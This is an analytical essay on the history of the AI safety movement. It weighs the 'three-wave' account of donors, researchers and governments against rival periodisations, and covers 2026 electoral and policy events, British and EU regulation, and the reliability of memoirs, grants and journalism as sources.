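The midterm elections of November 2026 gave a similar result. In a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. These figures are compatible, because data centres can be a major factor for a voter whose main issue is something other than AI.

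Public opinion plainly caused these votes, and candidates noticed it too. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centres. But people were worried about electricity bills, water, surveillance and jobs, and participants in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". A town that refuses a data centre may raise the industry's costs a little, but the company can build elsewhere, and nobody has to test a model more carefully as a result.

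Public opinion has had less effect on rules for the models themselves. The best example of its influence is probably Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026, which sped up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. The order came ten days after Coxon's resignation. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) describes possible presidential candidates hurrying to publish plans for AI at the time. They presumably thought voters cared. Public alarm may also have helped to produce the White House Accord later that month, but the alarm coincided with the security incidents, so their effects are hard to separate. Neither decision shows that fear of extinction in particular moved a politician.

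Bernie Sanders may be an exception. He met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a definition that might cover some existing models.

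The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats have since won both houses. The bill may now at least get a hearing in 2027, but to become law it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

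## What can historians say about the three-wave account?

The campaign for public support doesn't fit neatly into three waves, because it addressed a fourth audience and began only months after the movement turned towards Washington. Several writers have divided the same years differently. They disagree partly because they ask different questions, and much of what they know comes from people who took part.

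### Rival ways to divide the years

*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) divides the history by activity instead of audience. Ngo calls the period from 2005 to 2013 orientation, when people at FHI and on the early blogs were working out a view of the world. He calls the next wave mobilisation, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation, and both OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team began. In the current wave, he argues, the movement affects the whole world, and his examples are the collapse of FTX, ChatGPT, the open letters and the government safety institutes.

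He first presented this account to effective altruists in Boston in 2024, as advice. He argues that hits-based giving works for start-ups because a failed one only goes bust, whereas a bad law can do as much harm as a good law does good. So he wants people to take more care that their effects are good. He called the history "very stylized" and chose its starting date "a little arbitrarily". He also treats effective altruism and AI safety as one story, so his account includes a cryptocurrency fraud and starts five years after Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute.

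The *Timeline of AI safety* divides the years at almost the same points, but bases its periods on organisations and reputation. Until 2012 the new institutes were close to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. From 2013 to 2022 they moved away from it and became respectable. After ChatGPT was released, AI became widely known.

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) covers research on existential risk in general up to 2020. Its three waves are outlooks. One came from transhumanism and another from longtermism, the ethical view that the far future matters enormously. The most recent draws on disaster studies and environmental science and focuses on how global systems fail. Beard and Torres add that the waves did not replace one another and that many scholars moved between them.

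Most of these schemes have a boundary around 2013 and another in late 2022. This agreement is weak evidence for any of them, since almost any historian would put boundaries near landmarks as obvious as *Superintelligence* and ChatGPT.

The earlier example of the atomic scientists better explains why the advocates needed these audiences. Beard and Torres describe how scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn people about the consequences. Officials already knew who those scientists were. The founders of AI safety had built nothing comparable, so they had to find money and then rely on other people's scientific standing.

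Other writers compare the movement with religions. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Landau-Taylor argues that modern fears of technological doom affect believers much as expectations of the Last Judgment affected Christians, although those Christians were waiting for a utopia. He notes that the founders of such movements are often more careful about dates than their followers. Yudkowsky, for example, has spoken against forecasting when superintelligence will arrive. Landau-Taylor concedes that these patterns can't show whether a particular prophecy is true.

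### Landau-Taylor's two steps

Landau-Taylor's own history, written in January 2025, has two steps. About a decade earlier, activists convinced software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and the entrepreneurs built it. By the time he wrote, the activists were convincing Western governments of the same thing. Machine learning researchers appear in the essay mainly as recruits. From 2015, he says, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI companies to speak and hire at their conferences. This became contentious only in 2022, when prominent figures began to criticise the companies in public.

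He concludes that the movement has "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent", and is about to do so again. He argues that a government that believes AI is all-powerful will develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. He also sees no point in delay, because extra time helps only if society will handle AI better later, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse. In his view, delay would make sense for people who planned to take power themselves and needed more time to do it.

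Landau-Taylor says all this was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might inspire people to build the technology faster. Both knew the argument and agreed that this could happen, but neither explained why the benefits of the warnings would outweigh that risk. He was recalling private conversations from 12 years earlier. A reader discussing his essay on LessWrong pointed out that he had long belonged to the wider rationalist community, which makes him better informed than an outsider but less detached.

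His account of the entrepreneurs is well documented for DeepMind, but "caused" is too strong because Google and others were developing AI anyway. His prediction about the government has had mixed results. Washington has not taken over AI research, but in 2026 the Pentagon tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. The officials who did this despised the movement, so it is very unlikely to have persuaded them to want military AI.

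The argument against delay doesn't account for alignment research, which many advocates want time for and which can accumulate even while governments get worse. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also replied to Landau-Taylor that slower development leaves more time to act on accidents that do damage without killing everyone. The break-ins of summer 2026 were such accidents, and the White House responded within weeks, though weakly. Landau-Taylor's belief that there is no reason to expect superintelligence soon also looks less plausible now that AI is helping to speed up its own development.

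### The dates side by side

In a table of the movement's dealings with each audience, the gaps are mostly in the early years. If the movement had gone from one audience to the next, there would be long gaps in the later years as well.

| Years | Donors | AI researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2013 | Thiel and Tallinn support the Singularity Institute | Hassabis speaks at an FHI conference (2011) | Little organised work |
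| 2014 to 2018 | Musk gives $10 million (2015); Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority (2016) | Puerto Rico conference (2015); "Concrete Problems" (2016) | The Obama administration studies AI (2016); FHI opens its governance programme (2017) |
| 2019 to November 2022 | Vitalik Buterin gives the Future of Life Institute over $600 million (2021); the FTX fund opens and collapses (2022) | 69% of researchers in a survey want more priority for safety research (2022) | CSET opens (2019); Matheny joins the White House (2021) |
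| December 2022 to 2024 | Open Philanthropy gives RAND $26 million (2023) | Hinton and Bengio sign the statement on extinction (2023) | Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit (2023) |
| 2025 and 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects to give over $1 billion (2026) | 1,171 company employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | California's SB 53 (2025); White House Accord (2026) |

Policy work began well before most researchers would discuss the subject in public, and donors mattered throughout. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made his gift midway through the supposed researcher wave. It exceeded Open Philanthropy's total giving to AI safety between 2016 and 2023. The three waves fairly describe where advocates put most of their new effort, but not who was supporting them.

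### Britain

The most serious omission from the three-wave account is Britain. FHI and DeepMind were both based there, and the British government set up an expert body on frontier AI several months before Biden signed his executive order on AI.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) shows how late this change came. From 2016, British politicians worried mainly about bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". It also proposed a global summit on AI ethics, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but did little about either possibility. A section near the end of the government's 2021 AI strategy proposed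 work on catastrophic dangers. Yet in July 2022 ministers were still telling regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than "hypothetical" ones.

ChatGPT came out four months later. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His government gave £100 million to a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". In November Sunak held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China signed its declaration, which mentions problems of "alignment with human intent".

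The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and hired people from the movement, including Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It still tests frontier models, and in April 2026 it reported that an early version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

The British government entered the field by funding research, whereas in the usual account donors pay for research and governments come last, to make rules. Its taskforce had more than ten times as much money as Musk gave in 2015, and another state agency, ARIA, has since put about $74 million into research on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. But the government made no rules for frontier developers. Labour promised some before it won the 2024 election, and Ritchie and colleagues found a year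 later that it had not yet introduced them.

Ritchie and colleagues are not neutral, since they wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI and Anderljung had helped develop the idea of a compute threshold. Historians can easily check their dates but need to be more cautious about their praise for Britain's "global leadership".

### Brussels and the ethics scholars

The European Union's AI Act is far stricter than any US law on AI, and it began with concerns other than those of the AI safety movement. Ritchie and colleagues trace the EU's approach to a 2018 strategy that stressed data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, graded the uses of AI by risk, much as product-safety law does. The Future of Life Institute and others argued that the act should also cover general-purpose models, and ChatGPT made that argument much easier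 to win.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, and lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, far more than California can. A history that ends with the US government therefore leaves out the place where the movement's concerns got the most legal force, though the movement was only partly responsible for that.

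Researchers who study discrimination and other present harms usually appear in the three-wave account as critics, if at all. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both these researchers and the AI safety movement to the ethics of technology, the social study of science, and safety engineering, which has investigated industrial accidents for decades. Roytburg and Miller instead begin the history of AI safety with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

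Where a history of AI safety starts depends on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. A historian who adopted that definition would have to include the people who found racial bias in face recognition, and couldn't describe the field as the creation of a few bloggers and philosophers.

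The British record is a good reason to include them, because their worries dominated official thinking from 2016 to 2022, while officials paid little attention to the movement's. They also changed the movement. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, safety researchers responded to criticism of their narrow outlook by taking up broader subjects, such as how a whole system of people and machines can fail.

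### Did each audience lead to the next?

The three waves are more than a set of dates, because success with one audience helped to some extent with the next. Donors funded Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, doctoral fellowships, and the Center for AI Safety, which collected the scientists' signatures for its statement on extinction in May 2023. Officials listened to those scientists, and would hardly have responded the same way to a petition from philosophers. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts, and how the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, presented the statement as the settled view of experts, though they disagreed deeply.

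Other connections skipped a step or went in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy's money reached Washington through CSET, which relied on former intelligence officials and didn't need famous computer scientists to vouch for it. Hinton's authority came from decades of work on neural networks, in which the movement had no part. Governments then began to fund research themselves.

Ngo suggests a simpler explanation in the same talk. As AI gets more powerful, he says, everyone "just becomes an AI safety person". He thinks this happened first to the most far-sighted researchers, such as Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever, and is spreading through the rest of the field and then the government. If he is right, the waves mostly show the order in which people noticed what AI could do, and advocacy added little.

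The three-wave account fits the cases of Hinton and Bengio and the alarm over Mythos in 2026. It fits the surveys badly, because the median researcher's estimate of the danger was the same before and after ChatGPT. It also fails to predict what happened in 2025, when AI improved quickly but the American government lost interest in safety. One reader of the talk doubted that the danger would become a mainstream concern by default, particularly if AI began to improve itself faster than institutions could react.

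Comparing governments is a better test. They all saw ChatGPT at the same time, but Britain set up a body to test models, the EU widened a law it was already writing, and the US made companies report large training runs. If better AI alone explained these responses, they should have been more alike. ChatGPT's release evidently determined when governments acted, but the people and plans already in each capital strongly influenced what they did. The comparison is imperfect because governments had other motives too. Britain, for instance, was looking for a role of its own in the world after leaving the EU.

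*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws a bolder conclusion from the same events, that fear of losing control of AI now drives state policy. It cites the expert statements of 2023, then Biden's order, Bletchley and the new institutes. That sequence can't establish the conclusion, because ChatGPT came before all of these events and could also have prompted them. By mid-2025, Britain and the United States had also removed "Safety" from their institutes' names.

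### The Ahmed study

Outsiders have done little research on the movement. *From paperclips to bombs*, which examines how discussion of AI risk on LessWrong changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4, notes that the forum has received limited attention from academics. One of the few detailed studies is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. The five worked together at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, which lists the paper with a companion study of what people who work on alignment do.

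The team began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums of money. Ahmed says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they first looked at what his FTX Future Fund paid for. They then examined four activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community whose recruiting and research reinforced each other. They gave the example of an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, follows the debates on online forums, and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading papers on the same forums about making those models safe. Such members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas would keep reaching the public even if a donor disappeared. The community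 kept growing after FTX, one of its donors, went bankrupt.

This finding doesn't fit well with a history built around separate audiences. If Ahmed and her colleagues are right, the movement's members often went to work inside an institution instead of persuading it from outside. Matheny went from FHI to the intelligence agencies and then the White House, and Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to the government's AI Safety Institute.

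However, a team that starts with one donor's grants will mostly find people who share that donor's interests, and may also count some who don't. In a conversation with Hendrix (2024) published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed mentions computer science professors who used FTX money to get out of a semester's teaching and saw it as just another grant. The approach would also miss somebody like Hinton, who came to fear AI without belonging to the community. Studying a community can show how its ideas spread, but not whether an official would have decided differently without them.

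Ahmed is openly critical of the movement and told Overthink that many researchers regard its work as pseudoscience and fear-mongering. She has also described the study as a kind of contemporary history, written before people forget that there were alternatives.

### Memoirs, grants, court files and books

Most of the rest comes from participants. Ngo worked at OpenAI, and Émile Torres, now one of the movement's fiercest critics, spent ten years in its circles. Such people know things that nobody else does, but they have a reason to judge the work in a way that justifies their decision to stay or leave. What they wrote at the time is more useful than what they remember, because later events can't have influenced it. Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute is one example.

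Grant databases give dates and amounts but rarely the real reasons for a grant. The amounts are also hard to add up. One count of Open Philanthropy's itemised AI safety grants comes to about $177 million, while totals based on its yearly giving come to about $305 million. Published work can also get dates wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) dates the Future of Life Institute's $600 million to 2024, when Politico reported on the money, but Buterin gave it in 2021, before ChatGPT. The wrong date makes an early donation look like a reaction to later events.

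The emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are valuable because the founders wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. But lawyers chose them to win a case, so they contain much more about who controlled the company than about what its engineers were doing.

Journalists' books depend on who agreed to talk. For *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, many of whom had worked at OpenAI, but the company refused to cooperate. Sebastian Mallaby had long conversations with Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his book on DeepMind. Hao's book is therefore stronger on what employees disliked, while Mallaby's is stronger on how a founder understood his own work.

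Hindsight distorts all of these sources. Landau-Taylor says that many people foresaw the movement speeding up AI, but people also predicted many things that never happened, and they don't write essays about those predictions. He admits that his own prediction was only half right, because he and his friends imagined a race between countries and the race that happened was between American companies. A reader of Ngo's talk quoted somebody who thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause should have come out in spring 2026, when ordinary people would be frightened, but nobody could have known that in 2023.

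Successful projects also leave more evidence than failed ones. Landau-Taylor recalls that the early rationalists hoped to train people to think so well that they would be extremely competent at everything, and set up the Center for Applied Rationality to do it. They had given up on this by about 2017. Although it was a central aim for years, a story about donors, researchers and governments leaves it out because it didn't work. Researchers who read the arguments and weren't persuaded are missing too, because few of them wrote about the experience.

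The hardest questions are about what would have happened otherwise. Torres says in the conversation with Hendrix that without transhumanism, effective altruism and related ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". That claim is far too broad to check, but Alan Turing hoped in 1950 that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, so the ambition didn't depend on the movement. Transformer says a university could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, because training a language model then took only a handful of graphics chips.

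Historians can answer narrower questions better. Hassabis probably would not have met Peter Thiel in the summer of 2010 without the Singularity Summit. Historians can then ask who else might have funded DeepMind, and how long that would have taken. Because each further step is less certain, careful historians can agree about the meeting and still disagree about whether the movement made the world more dangerous.

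### Is environmentalism a fair comparison?

Ngo's warning about the current wave rests on a comparison with environmentalists. He claims that by blocking nuclear power they "caused climate change". He also blames them for laws that now obstruct clean energy, for population campaigns that hurt poor countries, and for holding back golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, but he credits them with helping solar power. He told his audience to take all this about 80% as strongly as he said it. Landau-Taylor also uses the nuclear example.

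The claim about climate change is too strong even at 80%. As one reader replied, oil, gas and coal companies were already causing it. Reactors could not easily have replaced the fuel in cars, furnaces and steelworks, and they also became very expensive to build. It is true, though, that Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while it was still burning coal, largely because of decades of campaigning.

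Ngo's claim about environmental law is better supported. Since 1970 American agencies have had to study the effects of major projects before approving them, and opponents of a wind farm or power line can use this requirement to delay it for years. Ngo's example, which he thinks was New York's charge for driving into central Manhattan, turned out less badly than he said. The review took years and the governor then blocked the charge, but the charge took effect in January 2025.

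He also leaves most of the successes off his list, and counting only failures could make almost any large movement look like a disaster. Environmentalists helped win cleaner air and water, and a treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

In 2026 Ngo himself made the most serious charge against AI safety, that its researchers helped to build what they feared. The comparison doesn't fit that charge, because campaigners against nuclear power left the world with fewer reactors and aren't accused of designing better ones.

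The three-wave account is more useful as a warning about laws. Legislators may write a rule for one danger and later find that people use it for something else, or that the danger has changed. Ngo worries that badly designed AI rules could stop companies from using new safety methods, and that limits on open models could hold back research into how models work. The American rules have had little chance to cause such harm, since they mostly require companies to publish and report information. Europe's are stricter, and Ngo suggests that they may be partly why the continent has so few AI start-ups. But Europe was far behind the United States before the AI Act came into force, so the law can't explain most of the gap.
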